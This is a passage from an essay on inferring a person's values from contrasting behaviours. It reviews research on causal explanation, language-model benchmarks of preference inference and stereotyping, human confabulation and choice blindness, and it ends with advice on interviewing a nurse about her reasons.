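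An unusual action can have the same effect as the professor's rule-breaking. In another experiment described by Hitchcock and Knobe, a man dies in a traffic accident on his way home. When told that he left work unusually early, people tend to think "if only he had left at his regular time". When told that he took an unusual route, they tend to wish he had taken his regular one. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people combine what usually happens and what ought to happen into a single sense of what is normal.

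They also argue that this habit is useful because it focuses us on what we should change. A student who failed a test could have avoided failing if a lion had eaten the teacher, but it makes more sense to think about drinking less the night before.

### When the unusual feature is the right answer

Citing the abnormal condition works well when the comparison case is normal. If a nurse spoke plainly to everyone except one patient, and a fire alarm was ringing during that conversation, the alarm is a good candidate for explaining the difference. But if the alarm rang during both conversations being compared, it fails Lipton's Difference Condition, even if it was memorable.

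The detail that explains the difference in behavior can also be ordinary. Patients often ask questions, so an explainer drawn to unusual details may overlook the young patient's question and cite the old patient's anxious daughter instead.

What counts as normal also depends on the explainer. The plain answer seems to need a reason if the explainer assumes that families usually ask staff to keep bad news from patients, while the soft answer does if it assumes that everyone expects openness. Two explainers could therefore cite different features of the same pair. This is a particular problem when the goal is to find out what the nurse values, because the explainer's own idea of how nurses should behave influences the explanation.

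Explaining an event also differs from describing a person. Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, gives a case in which Paul helps Linda. Almost everyone else helps Linda too, and Paul helps almost everyone he knows, but he has hardly ever helped Linda before. People attribute his help today to something about the occasion, but they would probably still call Paul a helpful person. Hilton argues that we explain the event by looking for what differs between cases, and judge the person by looking for what the cases of helping have in common.

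A value is a trait of a person, like Paul's helpfulness. A prompt like PLGA's, which asks for the preference that caused a difference, combines the tasks of finding a cause and judging a person. Hilton suspects that people also mix up these tasks, since the causes they give sometimes follow the pattern for judging a person.

The answer format also affects which causes people choose. In two of the studies Hilton reviews, the possible answers included combinations of causes, and participants chose combinations 61% and 48% of the time. In two studies that didn't list combinations, participants gave them 35% and 37% of the time. A prompt that asks for *the* reason could lead a model to name only one cause when two acted together, such as a patient's request and the fact that the patient was alone.

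### Do models follow the evidence?

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated users, for whom the best possible inference could be calculated. Each user had fixed preferences about a flight's departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user wanted. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

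| | After one choice | After five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal use of Bayes' rule | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to imitate the ideal | 57% | 76% |

Most of the untrained models learned little after the first choice. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that such models often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Price, like the hot stove, is the reason people would usually give.

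These models are now old, but the last row shows that training can fix much of the problem. Training a model to imitate the ideal assistant's guesses, including the wrong ones, worked better than training it on the correct answers, which brought Gemma to only 61%. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the trained models' internal states and found that the version trained on correct answers held more information about the user than it used in its recommendations. *BayesBench* (2026) found something similar with movie ratings. Models could work out what type of viewer a user was but did not reliably use this to predict the user's next rating.

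Models can also give too little weight to their prior beliefs. In a test reported in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model had a strong prior belief about a scientific hypothesis and then read new experimental evidence. Its confidence fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior belief. Combining the prior and the evidence with an explicit formula gave 0.74.

### When a value and a surface feature always occur together

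Suppose someone keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant might learn that this person values having a say in their treatment, or just that they like family doctors. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Deep Value Benchmark* and build a test around it.

In their test, a user repeatedly chooses between two AI tools. The preferred tool always combines one value with one surface feature, such as harm avoidance with formal language, while the other combines justice with informal language. After 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the researchers swap the features, so the tool that avoids harm now uses informal language. The model must predict which tool the user will pick. The generalization rate is the share of predictions that follow the value.

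The rate averaged 0.30 across nine models. All nine scored below the 0.50 expected from random guessing, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse overall. The rate was higher for tradition (0.51) and universalism (0.42) than for the other values.

As in the stove and flower example, the value and the surface feature always appear together, so the examples support both equally and the test measures what the models assume to begin with. That explains why 40 examples helped no more than five. It also means that 0.30 is not an error rate, because someone who always picked the formal tool may like formal language. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction.

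Even when the researchers explicitly instructed the models to go by the value, the rate rose only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning focused on the surface features. The models did well on separate questions that stated which values were involved, so they seem to have trouble working out which value a series of choices reflects. Values that someone sets out to express are easier to identify. *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations* found high recognition when one copy of a model wrote a text to convey a value and another copy had to name it.

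All nine models in the benchmark date from April 2025 or earlier, and no people took the same test. For contrast pairs, the more important question is how quickly a model would correct itself if the examples separated the value from the surface feature, but we don't know because the benchmark's examples never do.

### Predicting one person's values

A model's assumptions can be wrong about people in general, as well as about an unusual individual. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) made short statements out of answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on subjects such as religion, trust and politics. They held back some questions and predicted how 800 people had answered them.

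| Basis for the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographic facts only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's own statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer in the survey | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |

Given 200 statements from the person, GPT-4o did slightly worse than a rule that predicts the majority's answer for everyone. Given no statements, it scored ten points below that rule, so it was poor at estimating how a typical respondent would answer. The last two methods had the advantage of using other people's survey answers, which GPT-4o was not given.

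Newer work still finds this difficult. *ExpertIVS* (2026) hid one of 13 areas of a person's values and had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict it from the other 12 and some demographic facts. The model was right 57.4% of the time, and it did better on subjects where people broadly agree, such as ethical norms, than on divisive ones, such as economics. A good score where people agree may show only that the model knows the consensus.

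In *AI and My Values* (2026), a model inferred people's values from their casual conversations with a chatbot. Its ratings exactly matched their survey answers 30.1% of the time and came within one point on a six-point scale 63.6% of the time. One participant rated a secure and stable country at 5, but the model gave it a 2, which the paper describes as an inference from silence. Someone who cares about national security may well never mention it to a chatbot, so the model should barely change its estimate when the topic doesn't come up.

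Models also do better when a person's preferences fit a stereotype. In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI models, including three from the GPT-5 family, on long conversations with 1,000 simulated users who revealed their preferences only indirectly. The models were right 48.9% of the time when a preference fit the stereotype of that kind of person, 41.6% when it was neutral, and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. We would expect this pattern if the models relied partly on priors about groups.

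Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measured this reliance using real people's survey answers. They gave GPT-5.1 each person's demographic profile and checked whether its predictions were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's real answers were. The predictions were closer for 80.8% of people. When they replaced the model's predictions with the answers of another person from the same group, the figure was about 50%.

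That comparison makes the result look worse than it is. A profile leaves out most of what makes people differ, so the best guess from a profile alone will usually be close to the group's typical answer. The same caution applies to *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), in which six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, predicted the life satisfaction of 93,901 people. The predictions varied much less than the real answers but largely preserved the differences between social and economic groups. These are reasonable guesses about strangers, but a system might wrongly treat them as knowledge of the individual.

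Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a simulated conversation, and the 80.8% fell to 32.4%. GPT-5.1's predictions moved away from the stereotype but became less accurate. Their average correlation with people's real answers was 0.61 with a profile, 0.58 with no information, and 0.54 or 0.57 with a conversation, depending on its topic.

These assumptions affect what people get from a system. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding a user profile cut GPT-5.4-mini's score for including useful options from 86.5 to 46.9. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) describes how a model could recommend only films from a narrow range of years because a user had watched several from that period, although the year is probably not why the user liked them.

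### The case for strong assumptions

A model with no assumptions would be much less useful. Suppose that a scene contains 48 objects, exactly one of which matters to the user, and we have no idea which. Each object then has about a 2% chance of being the right one. Testing the right object with a pair that isolates it, and getting a result nine times more likely if the object matters than if it doesn't, raises its probability only to 16%, and we might have to test dozens of others before we got to it. If a model gives the right object a 50% chance at the start, we would test that object first, and the same result would raise its probability to 90%.

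*Agentic-Priors* (2026) measured this benefit on seven datasets of people's choices, including choices about cars and beer. A language model supplied the starting assumptions about a new user, and a statistical method updated them as the user made choices. At first this predicted choices better than starting with no assumptions. One observed choice closed the gap in accuracy on three of the datasets, but a lead of 2 to 4 percentage points remained at the end on three others. The model's assumptions therefore help most when we know almost nothing about a person, which is usually the situation with a single contrast pair.

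The same experiments support using a formula to update the probabilities. This was never significantly worse than having the language model predict directly from the user's choices, and on four datasets it was better by up to 17 points. In the stove and flower example, the language model would supply the 90% and the 10%, and ordinary arithmetic would produce the updated probabilities. Reserving a few percent for "something else" would be wise, because evidence can't raise the probability of an explanation that starts at zero.

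Strong assumptions make a model wrong mainly about people with uncommon reasons. In the kitchen example, all 100 users the model gets wrong are in this group, and a model with the same assumptions will probably misread them in other situations too. They have the most to gain from further pairs of behaviors, or from a system that asks them why.

### Checking what the answer depends on

Some simple changes to a prompt can show how much of an answer comes from the evidence.

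Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods together, so the order of the evidence does not affect the result. Real models often violate this rule, and *Everything Is Prediction* reports that their predictions depend on the order of the examples in the prompt. If a model gives the heat 90% when the stove comes first in the list and 60% when it comes last, we should ask several times in random orders and average the scores. But a stable answer may still be a bad one. When Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the users' flight choices, the trained models did about as well as before, but the untrained model was close to chance in either order.

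We can also test the model by adding an irrelevant feature, such as a radio playing in both kitchen scenes. Because the radio is in both, it can't explain why the user acted differently, so the model should assign it no probability as the reason. The relative probabilities of the stove and the flower should also stay the same. Adding a feature to only one scene is a less clear test, because that feature is a real difference between the scenes and should get some probability.

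We can describe the two kitchens without saying what the user did, and ask the model which difference would usually matter to people. If it gives the heat a 90% probability both with and without the behavior, the behavior didn't change its answer. That is correct for the first pair, which can't separate the stove from the flower, but wrong after the two flower pairs, when the probability should have dropped to 10%. So before we can judge the model's answer, we need to work out how much the behavior should have changed it.

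We can test the model by reversing the behavior, telling it that the nurse softened the news for the young patient who asked and was plain with the old patient who didn't. Respect for the patients' wishes is then a poor explanation. A model that still offers it is probably responding to the list of features and ignoring what the nurse did. This test needs a prompt that states which behavior happened in which situation, but PLGA's prompt doesn't.

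We could also check whether a model's mistakes favor common answers. *Group Preference Collapse in Personalized Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often a model wrongly accepts something as a user's preference when it is more popular than what the user really likes. For contrast pairs, we could count how often a wrong explanation names a more common reason than the true one. We would need cases where we know the true reason, such as simulated users. Unlike the users in the PLGA experiments, some of these would need unusual reasons, such as an allergy to the flower.

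## Asking the person, and when stated reasons are made up

The user with the pollen allergy could settle the question of the stove and the flower in one sentence if asked. But people also confabulate, making up reasons without realizing it, so a system that asks for reasons needs a way to judge when to rely on the answers.

### What people told PLGA

When PLGA queries the user, it is supposed to ask what caused the change in behavior. In the user study, Peng and colleagues instead asked people what they would prefer, which is an easier question. Twelve people aged 18 to 29 learned at a computer which objects the simulated robot might come across. They read six short scenarios, such as having guests over for dinner or needing to store food, and answered in their own words.

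The same people also did the job by correcting a list of relevant features that the language model had picked. They found this much more frustrating and tiring than describing a preference, and they didn't feel it worked any better.

The researchers then treated each person's corrected list as the truth and tested a robot trained on that person's description, which did better than robots trained without asking. The significance test they report compares it with the older method, which ignores preferences, so its advantage over the language model's own best guess is less certain.

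So a short description can replace a tedious list. But the description and the list came from the same person, thinking about the same imaginary dinner. If they agree, that shows the person was consistent and the system understood them. No participant had acted differently in two situations, so none had a change in behavior to explain.

### Letting the model ask the questions

Li and colleagues, who gave the example of the tennis reader, had GPT-4 interview people about what they wanted. They call this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). The model writes each question after seeing the person's earlier answers. The researchers tried three styles of question, which for the nurse might look like this:

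| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented case | "A patient hasn't asked about her prognosis, but she mentions a trip next summer. Would you tell her plainly?" |
| Yes-or-no question | "Should patients hear bad news before their families do?" |
| Open question | "How do you decide how much to tell a patient?" |

In the experiments, 388 people answered GPT-4's questions, wrote a paragraph about their preferences, or labeled examples. Each had five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. They then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from their earlier responses. GPT-4's score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2.

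The interviews improved GPT-4's predictions on all three subjects, although for email addresses only the invented cases made a statistically significant difference. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's own paragraphs in every comparison, but the groups were too small to be sure of the difference on the bread question. People who had talked to GPT-4 judged the new cases much as the others did, so the interviews didn't seem to push them toward particular answers.

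For email addresses, people's own written rules made the predictions slightly worse than having no information. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. This looks more like an oversight than confabulation, since the person had probably been thinking of ordinary addresses until the new case reminded them of others. That is a good reason to show people specific cases before asking them for a rule.

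Unlike the PLGA study, this one compared what people said with judgments they made afterwards. It therefore shows that people's statements help predict their judgments, but not that people know the reasons for those judgments. Someone could correctly tell GPT-4 that they avoid articles about politics but not know why.

### Treating silence as an answer

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also use what people leave out of their reasons. If someone prefers one mushroom to another and says the color and shape decided it, the system infers that the weight and smell didn't matter and uses this to generate more data.

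In the paper's example, each option has two features. A person prefers ⟨0, 1⟩ to ⟨10, 2⟩ and says that the first feature was the important one. The algorithm swaps the values of the second feature and keeps the preference:

⟨0, 1⟩ preferred to ⟨10, 2⟩

therefore ⟨0, 2⟩ preferred to ⟨10, 1⟩

With *k* unmentioned features, there are up to 2ᵏ − 1 such swaps. Each mushroom has six features, so a person who mentions only one can provide up to 31 extra comparisons without further effort.

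The swapped pairs resemble the constructed pairs described earlier, except that the system assumes the response instead of getting one from a person. That is risky when a reason is true but incomplete. Suppose the nurse explains the difference between the two patients by saying "He asked and she didn't". This leaves out three differences (the daughter, the patients' ages and the time of day), so the algorithm would invent seven new pairs. If the nurse speaks plainly only when the patient asks *and* no relative is in the room, four of the seven are wrong, because they show the nurse speaking plainly to a patient who asked with a daughter present.

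The researchers considered an even stronger version, which would let an unmentioned feature take any value. Both of the nurse's patients had a grim prognosis, so nobody would mention it when explaining the difference. That version would wrongly imply that the prognosis never affects how the nurse speaks. The version they chose avoids this mistake because it only swaps values that appear in the pair, and swapping "grim" with "grim" changes nothing.

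In simulations, the system needed fewer comparisons to learn when it had people's reasons, especially when only one of six features mattered. A study with 36 people gave similar results. Each person answered 30 questions, and those who also described the important features reported no more frustration than those who only compared mushrooms.

But the researchers had given these people a formula for how tasty each mushroom was, taught them to calculate the scores, and asked for preferences based on the formula. Someone who wrote "the color" was citing the formula, not their own taste. The study shows that people can pass on a reason they have been given, and that a system can learn from it.

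Neither study can show whether people know their own reasons. In the PLGA study, people's statements were the only evidence of their preferences, and in the mushroom study the researchers supplied the preferences. To check someone's self-knowledge, we need another way to find out what produced their behavior.

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) shows that asking people what they think can save them time. Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot preparing a meal. Comparing all the ways the robot could behave would have taken 153 questions, and participants answered about 41 before the half-hour limit. Saying or typing what they thought of the robot took just over six minutes. A language model turned their comments into rules for the robot, which the participants and three occupational therapists rated highly. Here too, the researchers didn't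 check the rules against later choices, and people can endorse a summary of themselves that doesn't improve predictions of their choices.

### Plausible reasons for the wrong thing

Psychologists can check the reasons people give by secretly controlling what influences their behavior. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected many experiments of this kind and added some of their own. In the best known, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

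The question about the stockings is a good example of one with a false presupposition. No pair was better than the others, so van Fraassen would say that people should have rejected the question. But someone who has just picked the best pair in a quality survey, and is then asked why, will tend to look for a reason to do with quality. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

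Another experiment is closer to a contrast pair. Storms and Nisbett gave people with insomnia a fake pill on two nights and told some of them that it would make them alert. Storms and Nisbett expected these people to blame the pill for their restlessness, stop worrying about it and fall asleep sooner. This group reported falling asleep 28% faster than on the two nights before. Others, who expected the pill to relax them, took 42% longer. The researchers then pointed out the change and asked for the reason, in effect asking, "Why did you sleep differently on these nights?"

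People who had slept better said they usually slept better later in the week, an exam was over, or things were improving with a roommate or girlfriend. Those who had slept worse gave similar reasons. Nearly all insisted they had forgotten about the pill after taking it, and they didn't recognize the researchers' explanation when they heard it.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people are asked why they did something, they work out what would plausibly cause that sort of behavior. If so, people who weren't there should give much the same answers. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having participants read a job application from a woman who wanted to be a counselor in a crisis center. They varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced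 their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how each fact would influence the ratings.

Participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects of the facts on their judgments of the woman's intelligence. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her and close to zero for her sympathy and flexibility. The outsiders did about as well as the participants on every question, reaching 0.98 for intelligence.

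Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This standard is useful here because the language model is an outsider. If the nurse's report and the model's guess are both "because he asked", the nurse may be relying on the same general knowledge as the model.

Such an answer may add little, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the patient's question made the difference. If 80% of nurses would mention it when it did and 60% would mention it when it didn't, then the nurse's mention of it raises the probability only to 57%. An unusual answer can tell us much more. The nurse might say that the old patient had fainted when she got her last test results. Suppose we would have given that explanation a 2% chance beforehand, and that 50% of nurses would mention it if it were the reason but only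 1% would otherwise. The answer then raises its probability to about 50%, and we can check the patient's chart to see whether she fainted.

### Defending choices they never made

An experiment that compares averages can't tell us which people gave the wrong reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. Three times per person, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

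People noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened, and at most 26% by the end of the experiment. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked very different. Some people explained their choice by citing a feature that only the face they had rejected had, so it can't have been the reason they chose. In an example the researchers give, someone who chose a blond woman and was then shown a dark-haired one might say they had chosen her for her dark hair.

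Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces people had really chosen, so we can't identify a made-up reason by how the person sounds. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that the ordinary explanations were made up too, but this result doesn't show that they were. Some people even gave the true reason for their original choice after a swap, such as saying they liked the woman's smile while holding a picture of the solemn woman they had rejected.

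We might expect people to know their moral views better than their preferences between strangers' faces, which matter little to most of them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people in a park a questionnaire with 12 moral statements. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime. A slip of paper with the original wording then came off the page, reversing the meaning of two statements but leaving the ratings unchanged. People read the reversed statements aloud and explained their ratings.

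| What the researchers reversed | Noticed at once | Noticed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of face | 13% | 26% at most |
| Answer about a moral principle | 34% | 44% |
| Answer about a current issue | 49% | 50% |

The totals include people who said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Altogether, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

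People noticed more of these changes than changes to faces, and they were more likely to notice when they had agreed or disagreed strongly. But even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at noticing. On current issues, politically active people noticed more. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found, according to its title, that personal relevance made no difference in young people.

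In both experiments, people received false information about what they had chosen. A careful interviewer wouldn't give false information on purpose, but could do so by accident. If our notes swap the two patients, the nurse may well accept them and explain something that never happened. So reading the notes aloud and asking "Is that right?" is a poor way to check them. It is better to ask the nurse to describe both conversations first.

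### Reasons to believe people anyway

Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions drew a lot of criticism. Critics objected that the two researchers never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of their statistical tests were inappropriate. A reanalysis of the job application study found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

Each correlation in that study also compares averages for only five facts about the applicant. With five points, a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.94 to 0.79, so we can't conclude much from it. The result for intelligence is more reliable.

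The averages also don't show individual differences. Each participant read only one version, with or without the woman spilling coffee, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to the other. A participant may have been right that the coffee put them off, even if it made little difference on average. Likewise, someone who had just finished a stressful exam may really have slept better because it was over, whatever effect the pill had on the group.

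Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though by their own account they predicted what would influence people about as badly as the participants reported it. They also say that their experiments don't show that people could never report their reasons accurately. Ericsson and Simon went further and defended verbal reports as a rich source of data. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes them as recommending that researchers combine such reports with other data. That seems the right approach for contrast pairs, where researchers can draw a possible explanation from the nurse's answer and test it against the nurse's behavior.

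A fairer test of self-knowledge would follow one person through many choices. For example, a nurse could respond to 60 written cases that independently vary the patient's question, the patient's age and who is with them. We could estimate how much each feature affected the nurse's responses, then ask the nurse to guess the same thing. The language model could also guess, from a description of the task. If the nurse's guesses were closer to our estimates than the model's, the nurse would know something that an outsider doesn't.

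Even the pessimistic theory predicts that people will often be right. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people report a cause accurately when it is easy to notice and seems a plausible cause of the behavior. They go wrong when the real cause is neither, or when something else fits better. For the nurse's two patients, the theory suggests these mistakes:

| Difference | How the nurse's own account might go wrong |
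|---|---|
| The patient asked | Mentioning it even if it had no effect, because it is an obvious and respectable reason |
| The daughter was there | Leaving it out if the ward disapproves of giving in to families |
| The patient was old | Leaving it out because it sounds like prejudice, or because the nurse never noticed its effect |
| It was the end of a shift | Missing it, or offering it as an excuse |

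It is difficult for the nurse to report whether the patient's age mattered, for two reasons. *Self-Knowledge*, a review of research on the subject, distinguishes things people are motivated not to know about themselves from mental processes they can't observe even without such a motive. Promising not to judge the nurse might help with the first but won't help with the second.

Stated reasons should also be more accurate soon after the event. Nisbett and Wilson note that people gradually forget the circumstances and fill the gaps with what usually causes such behavior, so later explanations should be more stereotyped. People have the clearest advantage over outsiders when the reason depends on a private fact, such as an allergy or an earlier conversation, though even then the fact may be true but not the reason they acted.

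### Does comparing two situations help?

Asking about two situations together could help people remember. If the nurse thinks about both patients, the daughter's presence may stand out more than it did at the time. The comparison also makes stock answers less useful. "I try to be kind" might answer "Why were you gentle with her?", but it doesn't explain why the nurse was less gentle with him.

There are also reasons to expect more confabulation. The question presupposes a reason and can sound like an accusation, so the nurse may feel obliged to give a reason that makes both conversations seem to follow one policy. Comparing the patients side by side also shows the nurse the same differences an outsider would see, and the nurse can pick the most sensible one without remembering anything.

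The insomnia study shows that people can answer this kind of question confidently and still leave out the pill. But the researchers didn't ask a comparable group about a single night, so we can't tell whether asking for a comparison made the answers worse.

Two student projects at Delft University of Technology used related kinds of question to learn what people value. In *Designing Graphical User Interface To Elicit Personal Values*, Krupskis (2023) asked people to compare options directly, for example whether water is more socially acceptable than soda at a party. In *Eliciting Personal Values through Isolation Questioning*, Mendez (2023) asked about each option separately. A program turned the answers into scores for how each option affected values such as health and enjoyment, and participants corrected any score that seemed wrong. Other students in the group tried both kinds of question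 in a text interface.

| | Average corrections, direct comparison | Average corrections, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Text interface | 0.8 | 5.1 |

The two rows show opposite results. Krupskis suspects that differences in procedure explain this, since participants in the text version with comparisons checked their scores alone and seemed satisfied sooner. The participants' corrections were also the only measure of accuracy. In any case, these questions compared two options in an imagined scene, whereas a two-situation question compares two things the person did.

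Written cases would make a direct test fairly easy. After a nurse had responded to enough of them, we would know which features affected that nurse's responses. We could then pick pairs of cases, ask some nurses why they had responded differently to the two, and ask others about only one. We would include a few pairs in which the nurse's responses differed by chance. The share of those pairs for which nurses still gave a reason would measure how much each question encourages them to make up reasons.

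Until someone has good results from a test like this, it seems sensible to use the comparison to jog the person's memory and to remove as much of the pressure as possible.

### What to ask the nurse

Some natural ways of asking about the two patients would probably make matters worse.

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Why were you honest with him but not with her?" | It accuses the nurse of lying. |
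| "Which of your values explains the difference?" | It assumes that a value was involved. |
| "Was it because he asked?" | It supplies a respectable answer. |
| "You told him plainly and softened it for her, didn't you?" | The nurse may agree even if it is wrong. |

An experiment by Nisbett and Wilson shows the problem with suggesting a reason to people when asking them to explain their behavior. People memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Almost nobody mentioned the word pairs as a reason. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of people said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But the people who said this weren't necessarily the ones who had been affected. For one target word, more than twice as many people reported an effect as the pairs could have influenced,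 and for another, nobody reported one.

A better interview might go in this order:

1. "How did you give each of them the news?"
2. "What do you remember noticing about each patient at the time?"
3. "Did anything lead you to put it differently? It could be one thing, several things or nothing in particular, and it's fine if you don't know."
4. "If he hadn't asked, what do you think you would have said? What if she had?"

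The first question lets us compare the nurse's memory with our notes before the nurse has seen them. In the second, we ask for observations before explanations, because a nurse who has already settled on a reason may remember mostly what fits it. If the nurse doesn't remember the daughter being there, the nurse is in a poor position to tell us whether the daughter had an effect, though she still may have had one.

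The third question allows two answers that we should record separately. "Nothing in particular" suggests that the difference was due to chance, so it is worth checking whether it shows up again. "I don't know" doesn't rule out any of the explanations. If an interviewer responds to either by asking "But if you had to say?", the nurse will probably produce a reason, which we should trust less than one the nurse offered freely.

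The fourth question should come last because it mentions a possible reason. It covers both directions, as the earlier checklist recommends. The nurse's answers are still predictions about imaginary conversations and may be wrong.

The order in which we mention the patients could matter too. Krupskis cites earlier work suggesting that when people compare X with Y, they concentrate on X and neglect Y. So "Why was he different from her?" might draw attention to the young patient's question, and "Why was she different from him?" to the daughter. We can alternate the order across several nurses or, if there is only one, ask about each patient separately before asking about the difference.

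Choosing when to ask involves a compromise. The nurse will remember the most on the same day, but we need repeated observations to know whether there is a difference to explain, and asking too early could change how the nurse behaves. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier studies in which people came to like a swapped option more within seconds of accepting it. A nurse who has just said "I'm always straight with people who ask" might also take more care to be straight with the next person who asks. The nurse could write a line or two after each conversation about what they noticed, and we could ask about the difference once the observations are complete. Writing notes might still affect the nurse a little, but it doesn't commit them to a reason.

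The interviewer should not be the nurse's manager, and should say at the start that neither way of breaking the news is the right answer. It also helps to ask about a few pairs of patients whom the nurse treated alike, so that the questions don't seem like a list of inconsistencies. Hall and colleagues similarly told participants that there was no time limit, and that the researchers had no political or moral agenda and wouldn't argue with anyone's opinions. Participants still left about half of the reversed answers uncorrected, so a friendly and neutral interview is not enough to make a stated reason reliable.

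Sometimes the nurse will give only a general answer, such as "I respect my patients' wishes". We should then ask how the nurse knew that these two patients wanted different things. If the nurse says that the young man asked and the old woman kept changing the subject, we have two features we can look for with other patients. Interviewers also have methods for getting from features like these to the values behind them, but they need the features first.

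## Deciding whether the answer names a value

Suppose repeated observations, the language model and the nurse's own account all indicate that whether the nurse speaks plainly depends on whether the patient asks. We then know what the nurse responds to, but not whether the nurse does so out of respect for patients' wishes, because people can respond to a question for many other reasons.

As with the robot and the drill, the reason for a behavior matters once conditions change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economics and machine learning infer preferences from behavior, describes the same problem in economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past sales to show what a cut would do. So economists estimated car owners' preferences and used them to calculate how owners would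 act under other tax rates.

### What else could make a question matter

The nurse may mainly want to spare people distress, and believe that patients who ask can cope with the answer. Sparing distress is also a value, but it differs from respecting wishes and leads to the same behavior only because of that belief. To tell them apart, we need a patient who asks but whom the nurse expects to take the news badly. A nurse who respects wishes will still answer plainly, while one who wants to spare distress will soften the answer. We should record what the nurse expects before the conversation, because afterwards the nurse will know how it went.

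Time and skill could also explain the pattern. Answering a question is quicker and easier than raising the subject with someone who hasn't asked, so a nurse who wants everyone to know the truth may tell only those who ask. With a free half hour and training in how to raise the subject, this nurse would be plain with the silent patients too. A nurse who respects patients' wishes would use the half hour to find out what the silent patients want, and would still be gentle with those who don't want to know.

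A new nurse may still be learning which wording works. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. If we assume only that the learner's average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, the observer can work out which option is best, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is than the others. The observer can learn more if the person settles into a noisy pattern of choosing better options more often, because the frequencies then reflect how much better each option is. We want to know how much the nurse would give up for a value, and the nurse's first months may be a poor guide to that.

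The nurse might also answer plainly because of pressure, since patients who get evasive answers may complain. To test this, we could compare conversations that a senior colleague can overhear with private ones, or see whether the nurse still answers plainly after moving to a ward with different customs. Behavior that goes against the nurse's own interests is more informative. If a doctor has told the nurse to say nothing and the nurse answers the patient anyway, pressure from the doctor can't be the reason. We learn less if the nurse obeys, because a nurse can respect patients' wishes and still be afraid of the doctor.

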